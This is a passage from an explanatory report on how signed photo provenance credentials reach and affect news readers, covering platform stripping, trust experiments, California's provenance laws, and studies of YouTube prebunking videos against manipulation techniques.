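This conclusion suits Microsoft, which runs data centres, but Nikon's experience partly supports it. An enclave alone would probably not have stopped the Z6 III from signing the fake, because the official firmware approved it. Young and colleagues acknowledge that designers also have to protect whatever goes into the enclave.

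Signing in a data centre also doesn't help someone filming an atrocity where the internet is down. The study accepts that such people need offline signing, and suggests that certificates state how secure the device is so that checking tools can take this into account.

### Making a real picture look synthetic

A forger can also use these systems to discredit genuine pictures. Suppose a real photograph shows police beating a protester. The forger opens it in an AI editing program, removes some litter from the pavement, and reposts it. The program correctly records that AI modified the picture. If a social media platform reduces this record to an "AI" label, viewers may conclude that the beating never happened.

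Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack, a term that also covers making synthetic media look authentic. The attack is a serious problem for provenance because every statement in the record is true. They propose showing more of the record, including a thumbnail of the original and the area that changed, so viewers can see that the edit affected only the litter. That requires platforms to preserve these details and viewers to look at them.

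Detection software is open to a similar trick. An attacker can generate a close synthetic copy of a real photograph, have a detector correctly identify the copy as AI-made, and use that result to cast doubt on the original. Young and colleagues consider a signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against false claims that it is fake. This works only if the photographer signed the file before the dispute began and people can find the signed version.

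### Cheaper attacks on devices

AI tools are making it easier to study how cameras work. *DOOM on the Nikon Z 6II camera* (Baeyens, 2026) describes how a hobbyist ran his own code on an older Nikon model after months of reconstructing its workings. AI agents helped him find bugs and wrote more than 16,000 lines of code for a simulated version of the camera, though he calls much of it "slop". His project did not involve Content Credentials. *Nikon cameras are being hacked with AI* (Nikon Rumors, 2026), a post the site labels as AI-generated, describes modified firmware for several other Nikon models. The post reported that none was publicly available for the Z6 III by mid-November.

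The two sources suggest that a maker can't count on its firmware being too obscure for outsiders to understand, though neither shows that AI has found a flaw in a signing system. Owners who can run their own code on a signing camera may be able to use its key to sign any file. Google requires hardware evidence that a device is running approved software before it issues a certificate, which should help prevent this if the hardware itself is secure.

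Manufacturers can use the same AI tools to look for flaws before they release a product. The heise commentary proposed that companies in the Content Authenticity Initiative test one another's firmware, even if this delays a launch. The case for doing so is stronger if AI tools make the testing cheaper.

### If the cryptography itself failed

Nikon could limit its revocation to its own certificates, but a break in a widely used signature algorithm would affect every manufacturer that relied on it. Nemecek and colleagues signed their test files with ECDSA P-256, a common algorithm based on elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could calculate an ECDSA private key from the public key, which anyone can read in a signed file's certificate. A certificate authority's key would be the most valuable target, because whoever had it could certify any number of fake cameras.

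Some replacements for ECDSA that are designed to resist quantum computers use a different kind of mathematics, based on lattices. A weakness in lattice methods would not expose ECDSA signatures, but it could make choosing a successor harder. Changing algorithms would also be slow if older cameras' security chips could not run the new one. Archives could protect existing photographs by adding a time stamp that uses a stronger algorithm before the old one fails. Once it has failed, a newly forged signature could look the same as a genuine old one.

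### Who would notice a signed fake

People can check a signature without judging whether the picture is real, but to revoke a certificate, someone must first discover that a device or key has signed something false. This was easy with the Z6 III because Horshack published his method and his picture of a pug flying an airliner was obviously fake. A forger who found the flaw first could have kept it secret and signed a believable picture of a flood.

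If fakes become undetectable, nobody will discover such a forgery by looking at it. People would have to learn of it from security researchers testing the camera, from a stolen key turning up, or from witnesses who know that the street was dry. Until then, the fake would have a valid signature, which could make it more convincing than a genuine photograph without one. A newspaper that receives a signed picture of a disaster still has good reason to phone someone who lives there.

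## Signed news pictures: how many reach readers and what readers make of them

A signed photograph's credential can help readers only if it survives publication and they understand what it means. An editor who receives the photograph by email can check the original file, but readers see it only after a website or social media platform has resized and compressed it, and many of them have never heard of Content Credentials.

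### Few published pictures carry a record

IPTC's web page *C2PA content credentials* reports the results of a regular crawl of news sites in many countries. On 1 July 2026 the crawler fetched 6,845 images and found C2PA manifests in 15 of them, or 0.22%. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, so the most common thing a reader could learn from a credential on these sites was that a picture came from OpenAI. The IPTC had signed four, Adobe three, and the design service Canva two. No camera or phone maker was among the signers, although a picture signed by Adobe's software could contain a camera's earlier manifest as an ingredient.

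Four of the 15 images were on the IPTC's own website. Most of the rest came from small or regional outlets, such as Kloop in Kyrgyzstan and Mauriactu in Mauritania, with one or two images each. These look more like files whose manifests happened to survive than the result of a newsroom policy of signing images. The count rose from four images on 19 May to 15 in mid-June and then stayed there, but the numbers are too small to establish a trend.

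The crawler receives the same files as a reader's browser, so it can't tell a photograph that nobody signed from one whose manifest the publisher's software deleted. Two of the 15 records failed the IPTC's checks, one because its certificate had expired and the other because the image data had changed after signing. Such changes typically happen when a content delivery network, a set of servers that keep copies of a site's files close to its readers, re-encodes a picture.

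### Platforms strip or ignore credentials

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a Content Credentials manifest, and posted it to eight social media platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the manifest. Only YouTube labelled the video, and viewers had to open the description to see the label, "Altered or synthetic content". Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the largest platforms, are all members of C2PA's steering committee.

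The online publication Indicator tested whether platforms labelled AI content as they had promised. In its first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. In a later audit of more than 200 images and videos, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved. The missing labels were partly due to the generators, since Meta did not seem to add credentials to pictures made with its own AI tool.

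These tests used AI-made files, so they show how platforms treat credentials but not how many genuine photographs lose theirs. A platform that deletes the manifest from an AI video probably deletes a camera's manifest too, but neither outlet reported testing this. Indicator's percentages are an even less reliable guide, because a platform can label a picture after reading a watermark or asking the person who posted it, without keeping any credential. TikTok has used several such methods to label over 3 billion items as AI-generated, according to a C2PA (2026) announcement. The announcement does not include a figure for photographs that TikTok displayed with proof of their origin.

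Governments have a simpler task than newspapers, because they make and publish their own material and can sign it in an office with a good internet connection. In October 2026 the UK government's communications service announced a trial of C2PA credentials, lasting a few weeks, on some of its digital content. Someone who doubts a video of a minister can check the file with a free tool, such as Adobe's Inspect, to see whether it came from an official source. But a video without credentials isn't necessarily fake, because only some official content has them. People also can't check a genuine video this way if they find it on a platform that strips the credentials.

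### What a label does for trust in an outlet

In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (2026), Trattner, Forstner and colleagues tested whether credentials would make a difference if they reached readers. The study included 6,114 adults, about 2,000 each from Norway, the UK and the US. Each person saw six previews of news articles from their own country, mostly about finance and economics, with a headline, a picture and a short introduction. Three previews came from an outlet with high public trust and three from one with lower trust: NRK and ABC Nyheter in Norway, the BBC and The Sun in the UK, and CBS News and HuffPost in the US.

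The previews differed in what appeared beneath the picture. Some had no label, some had only a Content Credentials logo, and others added details such as the photographer, date and place. The fullest version also described how the outlet had verified the picture and what edits it had made. After each set of three previews, participants rated their trust in the outlet and the credibility of its images on seven-point scales. They also rated transparency, meaning how clear it was who had made a picture, when, and with what changes. The table shows the average change compared with no label.

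| Label | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of its images | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Source details | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full details | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

A full label raised trust by about half a point, a modest but useful gain. That is roughly half the gap between low-trust and high-trust outlets, which participants rated about one point apart when there were no labels. Low-trust outlets gained about 0.05 points more than the others for each step up in detail. Trattner and colleagues found no sign that the effect on trust depended on a participant's age, gender or politics.

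The logo alone did little to raise trust, and in the US it did not raise it at all. This matters because most readers would see only a small icon on a crowded screen, and would usually have to click to open the fuller record. Trattner and colleagues acknowledge that their previews made the label unusually prominent. The effect would probably be smaller on a working news site.

### Why more trust isn't better discernment

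The experiment can't show that labels help people tell honest pictures from deceptive ones, because it included no deceptive ones. The researchers used only stock and editorial photographs and deliberately left out AI-generated images. Measuring discernment requires comparing how much a label changes belief in each kind of picture. A label that made people slightly more likely to believe every picture, including fakes, would have produced the same results.

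It is also unclear whether the extra trust was deserved. Participants became more willing to trust information from the outlet in general, although a credential on a photograph of a stock exchange is evidence only about that photograph. In a 2024 survey that the researchers used to choose the outlets, 15% of people in the UK trusted The Sun and 63% distrusted it. A genuine photograph gives neither group a reason to change its mind about the newspaper's articles.

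Trattner and colleagues also made up some of the details on the labels. They could seldom find out how an outlet had edited a picture, so they used the same placeholder text throughout, and they invented some other details that were not public. Trust still rose, but participants could not check a signature and were responding to the appearance of a detailed record, which a forger could add beneath a fake picture. The label therefore needs to appear somewhere the forger can't write, such as the browser's own menus, and only after software has checked the signature.

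### What readers do with damaged records

An earlier experiment, reported in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023), did include deceptive posts. The researchers showed an imitation Twitter feed to 595 people in the US and UK. Each person rated nine posts, seven with images and two with videos, then rated them again with C2PA-style records attached. In five posts, the picture matched the claim. Of the four deceptive posts, two combined material from different sources and two paired a genuine picture with a false claim. One of the genuine pictures showed a meteor that seemed to be falling into a volcano but had landed about 10 kilometres away.

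About half of the participants saw a normal record on every post. The others saw a mixed feed, in which some records were "incomplete", meaning someone had edited the picture with software that didn't update the record, and some were "invalid", meaning someone had tampered with it. The researchers didn't explain these terms because platforms rarely explain new labels. The table shows how much belief in the posts' claims moved on a five-point scale after the records appeared.

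| Record shown | Honest posts | Deceptive posts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, on every post | +0.02 | −0.35 |
| Normal, in a mixed feed | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

The first row is the best evidence that credentials can improve discernment. Belief in deceptive posts fell while belief in honest ones hardly changed, so the gap between them widened by 0.37 points. Everyone rated the plain feed first, and a second viewing might make people more sceptical of all posts, but the near-constant belief in honest posts suggests that repetition had little effect.

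However, the improvement depended on forgers leaving the record in place. For the pictures that combined several sources, the record displayed the originals, so anyone who opened it could see how the picture had been faked. A real forger would delete the record or never create one.

The last two rows show that flawed records can hurt honest photographers too. An incomplete record lowered belief in honest posts' claims and reduced trust in the posts by 0.53 points, while an invalid one reduced trust by 1.14. Feng and colleagues concluded that people confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture. An honest local reporter who crops a photograph in an old program could therefore lose half a point of belief. An invalid record also lowered belief in honest posts more than twice as much as in deceptive ones. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because most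 figures in the table rest on only one or two posts. Each post in the mixed feeds also always had the same type of record, so some posts may simply have been easier to doubt.

The same posts with the same normal records scored 0.08 points higher on trust when other posts in the feed had damaged records. This small effect suggests that readers judge a picture partly by the labels on other pictures in the feed.

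AI labels can also affect how readers judge claims shown with unlabeled pictures. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) asked 1,354 people in the EU and the US to judge whether claims in social media posts were true. Some claims came with AI-generated images and others with human-made ones, and two of the three groups saw labels on most of the AI images. The labels made people slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI images. But they also made people more likely to reject true claims with AI images and to believe false claims with real photographs, which had no label. Overall discernment fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41 on a scale where zero means people can't tell true claims from false ones.

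This is the implied truth effect that Google gave as a reason for signing ordinary photographs. Signing them could create the opposite problem. If readers take an AI label to mean "false", they may also come to take a camera's credential to mean "true" and doubt pictures without one.

### What a missing signature means

That doubt isn't always a mistake. How suspicious people should be of an unsigned picture depends on how many genuine pictures have signatures.

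In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pictures, 900 are real, 100 are fake, and none of the fakes is signed. If none of the real pictures is signed either, an unsigned picture has a 90% chance of being real. If photographers' devices sign nine in ten real pictures, only 90 real pictures remain unsigned, alongside the 100 fakes. An unsigned picture then has a 90 in 190 chance of being real, or 47%.

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence. If r is the share of all pictures that are real and s is the share of real pictures that are signed, then

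P(real, given unsigned) = r(1 − s) / [r(1 − s) + (1 − r)]

| Real pictures that are signed | Unsigned real pictures | Unsigned fakes | Chance that an unsigned picture is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 8% |

As more real pictures are signed, the chance that an unsigned one is real falls slowly at first and then quickly. When half of real pictures are signed, an unsigned one is still probably real, and the odds become even only when the signed share reaches 89%. News sites in 2026 are close to the top row of the table, so readers are wrong to distrust a picture just because it has no credential.

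A picture counts as signed here only if the signature reaches the reader. If cameras signed nine in ten real pictures but platforms stripped nine in ten of those signatures, only 9% of real pictures would arrive signed, and an unsigned picture would still have an 89% chance of being real. Stripping therefore protects the reputation of unsigned pictures by making the signing system nearly useless.

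Signed fakes change the result only slightly. If forgers got 10 of the 100 fakes signed, for example by photographing a screen, the chance that an unsigned picture in the 90% row is real would rise from 47% to 50%. Signed pictures would become slightly less reliable, since about 1% of them would be fake.

### People who can't sign, or dare not

The human rights group WITNESS is concerned about people whose footage remains unsigned. Some can't sign because they have an old or cheap phone, or because their only copy has passed through a messaging app that removed the record. Others could sign but are afraid to, because the time, place and type of phone in the record might help the police identify them.

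Suppose such a person films soldiers firing on a crowd. If nearly every genuine video carried a credential, as in the 90% row of the table, a government spokesman could ask why this one doesn't, and the question would sound reasonable. The liar's dividend would then be largest against the witnesses with the least protection. Arosha Bandara, a researcher at the Open University in Britain, described the general danger to The Washington Post as a "potential dystopia" in which people have to mistrust every photograph and video until someone authenticates it.

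The Pixel's single-use keys let a protester sign a picture without revealing her name. This only partly addresses the fear of being identified, because other details in the picture or its record could still reveal who she is, and she may not believe the manufacturer's promises.

Another reply is to make signing so cheap and automatic that almost everyone has it. In the table, raising the share of real pictures that are signed from 90% to 99% would cut the number of unsigned ones from 90 to 9, but each of those nine would then be much harder to believe. Those nine would probably come disproportionately from people in poor countries or under repressive governments.

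A better reply is that a missing signature is evidence of fakery only to the extent that the photographer could easily have signed the picture, so the whole population is the wrong comparison. Suppose 100 of the 900 real pictures come from a region where only 5% of real pictures are signed, and the region has its proportionate share of the fakes, about 11. An unsigned picture from there still has a 90% chance of being real, however common signing is elsewhere. An editor who knows which phones people use in the region can reason this way.

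If everyone excuses unsigned pictures from one region, forgers will say their fakes came from there. If all 100 fakes are attributed to that region, the chance that an unsigned picture said to be from there is real falls to 49%. Excusing a missing signature is then only as reliable as the editor's independent evidence that the picture came from the region.

### What California will require

California's lawmakers have decided to increase the number of signed pictures and stop platforms from stripping the signatures. *AB 2713* (2026), a report by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a three-step plan: label AI-generated content "fake", label much real content "real", and have platforms display the labels. The words "fake" and "real" confuse origin with truth, but the statutes are worded more carefully and mostly concern origin.

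The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), known as AB 853, places duties on three groups:

- From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must look for standard provenance data in the content they distribute, tell users whether it exists and what it says about the content's origin, and let them inspect it. They must not knowingly strip it, as far as this is technically feasible. These duties cover social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users.
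- From 1 January 2027, websites and apps that let people download generative AI systems must not knowingly offer one that fails to add the hidden disclosures California requires in AI-made content.
- From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must build in the option of a hidden record containing the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. The device must add this record by default. The duty applies only to devices first produced for sale in California from that date, and only as far as is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards.

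Each violation can cost $5,000, and for large online platforms and device makers every day counts as a separate violation.

On 30 September 2026, the governor signed a law revising the platform rules. It extends the ban on stripping provenance data to files that users download, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026). Under the law, platforms don't have to keep or display personal information, so they can remove a photographer's name, but they must try to preserve the record that a camera took the picture. This should help people who are afraid to sign, as long as platforms separate the two kinds of data correctly.

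Keeping the manifest will not be enough if platforms go on resizing pictures, because resizing makes the manifest invalid. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, an invalid manifest harmed honest posts more than anything else did. A platform can avoid invalid manifests by checking the original on arrival and then signing a new manifest that records the resizing, but the law doesn't specify that method. A platform that kept broken manifests and displayed a warning beside each could make readers distrust many genuine photographs.

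The device rule will also take years to have much effect. People will keep using phones made before 2028, and owners of newer ones can presumably turn off the default signing. Those who turn it off for their own safety will be taking unsigned pictures, which the law is designed to make less common.

California's rules for AI companies require them to mark AI-made media, which may make an unsigned photograph more likely to be real. A companion law (text in CalMatters, 2026) requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in the state to put a hidden disclosure in the pictures, video and sound it produces, as far as this is technically feasible. The law took effect immediately on 30 September 2026 and removed an exemption for systems with fewer than a million monthly users (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). If half of the 100 fakes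 in the example carried this disclosure, only 50 would remain in the unsigned group. With nine in ten real pictures signed, an unsigned picture would then have a 64% chance of being real instead of 47%. But people who intend to deceive are the most likely to remove the disclosure or use a tool that doesn't add one, so the real benefit could be much smaller.

### Unsigned pictures when detection fails

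No one has to tell a fake from a real photograph to read a valid credential or to meet the duties California places on platforms and device makers. Detection still matters for unsigned pictures, and it matters more as signing spreads.

Suppose nine in ten real pictures are signed, leaving 90 real pictures and 100 fakes without signatures. A detector that is right about 95% of each kind would pass about 86 of the real pictures and 5 of the fakes, so an unsigned picture that passed would have a 94% chance of being real. People without a credential could still have their pictures judged fairly. If fakes become undetectable, the detector passes real and fake pictures at the same rate, and the chance stays at 47% (90 of the 190 unsigned pictures) however many times anyone runs the test. Editors would then have to find out who took the picture and who else was there, which a newsroom can sometimes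 do but a reader scrolling through a feed almost never can.

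## The YouTube prebunking experiments: teaching people manipulation techniques

A reader who can't find out where a picture came from can still examine how the post around it is meant to persuade. Blaming one group for a complicated problem, or insisting that there are only two options, is the same trick whether the post's picture is real, synthetic or missing. In 2022, psychologists and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, reported testing whether a short YouTube advertisement could teach people to notice such tricks.

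### From vaccines to manipulation techniques

The advertisements apply inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ to build up its defences, and McGuire thought that exposing people to weakened arguments against a belief could similarly help them resist stronger ones. He began with beliefs that people hold firmly but have never had to defend, such as the value of brushing their teeth.

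An inoculation first warns people that someone may try to mislead them, which gives them a reason to pay attention. It then shows them what the attempt might look like, using an example too weak or silly to convince anyone, and explains what is wrong with it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) reports that McGuire found this protected beliefs better than giving people more supporting arguments. It also cites a 2010 meta-analysis, which found that the protection extended to counterarguments the treatment had not mentioned.

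Prebunking can target a particular claim or a technique that many claims share. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested an example of each. The claim-based inoculation text addressed a petition that misleadingly suggests scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the climate. Estimates of scientific agreement fell from 84% to 80% among people who read only the petition, but rose from 85% to 92% among those who read the inoculation text first.

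Claim-based prebunking tends to have larger effects, but organisers have to know the claim in advance. Technique-based prebunking avoids this problem because the same few techniques appear in claims about vaccines, elections and wars. Organisers also don't have to decide what is true, which is often difficult in politics. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) found that a 15-minute game teaching such techniques made players more resistant to misinformation that had gone viral on social media.

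### The videos in the laboratory

Games reach only people willing to play them, so Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five animated videos of about 90 seconds each. Each covers one technique:

- emotionally manipulative language, which uses words chosen to provoke fear or outrage
- incoherence, or making arguments that contradict each other
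- false dichotomies, which present two options as if there were no others
- scapegoating, or blaming a person or group for a wider problem
- ad hominem attacks, which target the person making an argument instead of the argument

The examples are humorous, fictional and free of party politics, so that viewers don't become defensive. The example of incoherence comes from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

In six randomised experiments, about 6,500 American adults watched either one of these videos or a video of similar length about freezer burn. Each person then saw ten invented social media posts, each randomly shown in either a version that used the technique or a neutral version of similar content and length. Participants rated on seven-point scales whether each post used the technique, how confident they were about that, whether the post was trustworthy, and whether they would share it. For every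 rating except confidence, the researchers measured discernment, defined as the gap between a person's average ratings of neutral and manipulative posts.

The table shows the effects in the first five experiments as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If d is 0.5, a randomly chosen person who saw the video has a 64% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen person who didn't. If d is 0.2, the chance is 56%.

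| Video | Recognising the technique | Confidence | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Ad hominem attacks | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The four values of 0.11 or less could be due to chance. A sixth experiment retested the emotional language video a year later and found somewhat larger effects, regardless of the order of the questions. The videos worked about equally well for people on the political left and right.

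Every video improved recognition of the technique more than it improved judgements of trust or decisions about sharing. This is unsurprising because the videos teach recognition, but recognition matters less to society than the other two outcomes. Manipulative posts weren't necessarily false, so the experiments tested whether participants could tell manipulative wording from neutral wording, not whether they could tell true claims from false ones.

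### The test on YouTube

For the field study, Roozenbeek and colleagues ran the emotional language and false dichotomy videos as advertisements before other YouTube videos. They targeted English-speaking adults in the United States who had recently watched political or news content. Over 15 days YouTube showed the advertisements to about 5.4 million people, and 967,347 of them watched for at least 30 seconds. Each of these views cost about $0.05.

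Within 24 hours, YouTube showed a random 30% of these viewers one optional question. Viewers read a headline, such as one claiming that the only choice was between better schools and tackling street crime, and picked the technique it contained from four possible answers, one of them correct. The median delay between advertisement and answer was 18.4 hours. The question was answered by 11,432 viewers and by 11,200 similar users who had seen neither video.

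Viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often, an effect size of 0.09 on Cohen's h, a measure for comparing two proportions. If about half of the untrained users answered correctly, that would be a gain of 4.5 percentage points. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect below 0.10 would be too small to be of interest, so the result fell just short of their threshold. The effect was 0.13 for the false dichotomy video and 0.05 for the emotional language video.

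An effect this small could still be worthwhile at this price. If each view costs five cents and about one in 20 viewers benefits, it costs roughly a dollar to enable one more person to name the technique the next day. Similar videos have since had more than 42 million views in Germany.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the result. People could skip the advertisement, so those who watched for 30 seconds may have been more attentive than the comparison group to begin with. More importantly, all six headlines in the study were manipulative, so a viewer who had just learned about false dichotomies and now saw them everywhere would have scored well. The study therefore couldn't show whether people had become better at telling manipulative headlines from honest ones or only more suspicious.

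### Better judgement or more suspicion

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people distinguish a signal from noise, offers a way to separate better discernment from greater suspicion. It assumes that every post gives the reader some impression of how manipulative it is. Manipulative posts give a stronger impression on average, but their impressions overlap with those of other posts. The reader flags any post whose impression exceeds a personal threshold. Training can improve discernment by reducing the overlap, or it can increase suspicion by lowering the threshold.

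The usual measure of discernment is called sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(share of manipulative posts flagged) − z(share of honest posts flagged)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive for higher proportions and negative for lower ones.

Suppose that before training, people flag 60% of manipulative posts and 30% of honest ones. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.30) is −0.52, d′ is about 0.78. The table compares two possible results of training.

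| | Manipulative posts flagged | Honest posts flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 0.78 |
| After training that raises suspicion | 75% | 45% | 0.80 |
| After training that improves discernment | 75% | 30% | 1.20 |

A study that used only manipulative posts would show the same improvement in detection in both cases, from 60% to 75%. But in the first case, d′ barely changes, because people have mostly become more willing to flag any post. In a feed of 1,000 posts of which 100 are manipulative, they would catch 15 more manipulative posts but also wrongly flag 135 more honest ones.

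Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, argued that something like this had happened in research on two online games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. Players of *Bad News* spread invented misinformation to learn how it works. The two psychologists used AUROC to reanalyse five earlier studies. Here, AUROC is the probability that a player rates a random true item as more reliable than a random false one. Like d′, it separates discernment from suspicion, but it needs fewer assumptions about the shape of the curves.

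In the largest study, with 13,564 players of *Bad News*, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.88 to 0.91. But the study used only two true items: that Donald Trump wanted to build a border wall and that Britain would leave the European Union. Players already rated these 6.1 out of 7 for reliability, so even a game that made people doubt everything might not have lowered the ratings much.

A smaller study used less familiar true items, such as a fall in the Super Bowl's television ratings. Among its 96 players, AUROC rose only from 0.73 to 0.75, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated both true and false items as less reliable after the game. The original paper's analysis excluded the three true items and covered only the 18 false ones, so it did not show that ratings of true items had also fallen. The results for *Go Viral!* were a little better. In one study, AUROC rose from 0.86 to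 0.89 among players, but it also rose from 0.84 to 0.86 in the control group.

This criticism applies only partly to the videos. In the laboratory, every participant rated both neutral and manipulative posts, and the gap between the ratings widened. If the videos had made people equally more suspicious of both kinds, the gap would have changed little. The YouTube result, however, could reflect a general increase in suspicion.

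### The replies and a new trial

Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a second study that collected new data the following year and also found more suspicion without better discernment. Supporters of inoculation responded with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall.

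This is the best evidence that the training can work as its designers intended, and it uses the kind of analysis the critics had asked for. But two of its five authors, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, also worked on the YouTube study, and Stafford describes the 33 experiments as the proponents' own. A pooled analysis also depends on the design of the original studies. If many of them used true items that were obviously true, as the largest *Bad News* study did, the pooled analysis would have the same problem.

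A trial by other researchers found that inoculation against emotional language improved discernment only when combined with a reminder to think about accuracy. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, cite this result as one reason for adding a caution to one version of their own training, which reminded people that using a persuasion technique doesn't make a claim false. To develop the training, they had a language model label the persuasion techniques in 214,646 fact-checked claims, and sorted the techniques into 13 groups. They then taught these groups to some of the 749 American adults in their experiment.

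Participants rated how believable they found 20 claims on a seven-point scale. Seven claims were true, and 13 were false and written by AI. Compared with no training, the version with the reminder widened the gap between belief in true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could easily be due to chance. For claims on topics that participants called unfamiliar, the gap widened by 0.42 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.80. Belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in every group.

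The trial therefore gives little support to the fear that such training makes people cynical, but it also showed no clear benefit on average. The gain on unfamiliar topics is plausible, because people who know nothing about a subject can judge a claim by little except how it is presented. But this result is uncertain, because participants reported their familiarity after the training, which might have affected their answers, and more people dropped out of the groups that learned techniques (15%) than out of the others (8%).

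Guo and colleagues found a clearer reason to include the reminder when they gave the same lessons to AI models. Without it, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash became less likely to accept true claims and no less likely to accept false ones. The model improved on both when the reminder was included. People showed no such difference, but the reminder is only one sentence long and warns against an easy mistake, since charities, doctors and honest politicians use emotional language too.

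### How fast the effect fades

The YouTube study tested people within a day of seeing the video. Maertens and colleagues followed 11,759 people across five experiments, some for about a month. They also tried several kinds of booster (a second treatment about nine days after the first). The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, relative to people who had no training.

| Training | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days, no booster | After 29 days, with a booster |
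|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the climate petition | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24 (unclear) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Emotional language video | 0.30 | Not measured in this experiment | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The game had the largest immediate effect, but most of it faded within nine days. The video's initial effect was much smaller, but more than three quarters of it appeared to last for a month.

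How long the video's effect lasts is less certain than the table suggests. According to the paper's abstract, the video can remain effective for a month, but according to its discussion section, the effect lost statistical significance within two weeks. A later paper from some of the same researchers cites work in which the effect of this video faded within 48 hours. These differences may arise partly because being tested acts as a booster. People in the month-long experiment rated posts immediately after the video, which let them practise what they had learned. Someone who sees an advertisement before a football clip usually gets no such practice.

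Three boosters for the video produced different results. A short film that repeated how to spot manipulative language gave an effect of 0.44 at 29 days, larger than the original effect on the first day. Showing the original video again gave 0.25. A film that only reminded people of the threat gave 0.26, hardly better than the 0.23 without any booster. Across the experiments, people's memory of the training predicted their resistance better than their motivation to resist did. This partly revises McGuire's theory, in which a sense of threat accounts for much of the resistance.

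This makes prebunking a recurring expense for campaign planners. An election authority that runs the videos once in spring can't expect much effect from them in November. Short reminders are probably a better use of money than longer videos, because Maertens and colleagues found that a short video could work as well as a long one.

### Whether people share less

Recognising manipulation in a test is much easier than noticing it while scrolling, because people can see from the test question what to look for. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) removed that cue in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. About 3,800 people scrolled through an imitation social media feed, liking and sharing posts as they normally would. Partway through, they watched either the emotional language video from the YouTube study or an unrelated one.

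In two experiments with real tweets, the video had no effect on whether people liked or shared emotional posts. A third experiment used the invented posts from the original laboratory studies, which covered all five techniques, and sharing didn't fall there either. Sharing fell only in the fourth experiment, where every manipulative post used emotional language. The effect was 0.16, close to the 0.21 in the original study. The video could change what people shared, but only in a feed that closely resembled a test, and real feeds are much more varied and distracting.

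Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tested the same video on Twitter in two advertising campaigns, in 2021 and 2022, aimed at followers of accounts that had posted misinformation. They found no meaningful change in what people posted or shared. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of tweets with links pointed to unreliable sites in both the group assigned the inoculation video and the group assigned an unrelated one.

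The researchers couldn't have detected a modest effect from these campaigns. To protect privacy, Twitter showed the advertisements to only about 30% of the people on the researchers' lists and filled the remaining places with other users. Only about a quarter of those targeted watched the video. So at most 7.5% of the people whose tweets the researchers analysed had seen it, and nobody knew which ones. If the video had made its viewers share 10% less misinformation, the average for the whole group would have fallen by only 0.75%.

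The researchers also doubt that even a perfect experiment would find a large effect. Most users share no misinformation, and many who do are acting out of habit or political loyalty. A video can influence only the rest, and only if they watch it, remember it and then see something they would otherwise have shared. The researchers suggest that prebunking may do more to protect people who see misinformation than to stop those who spread it.

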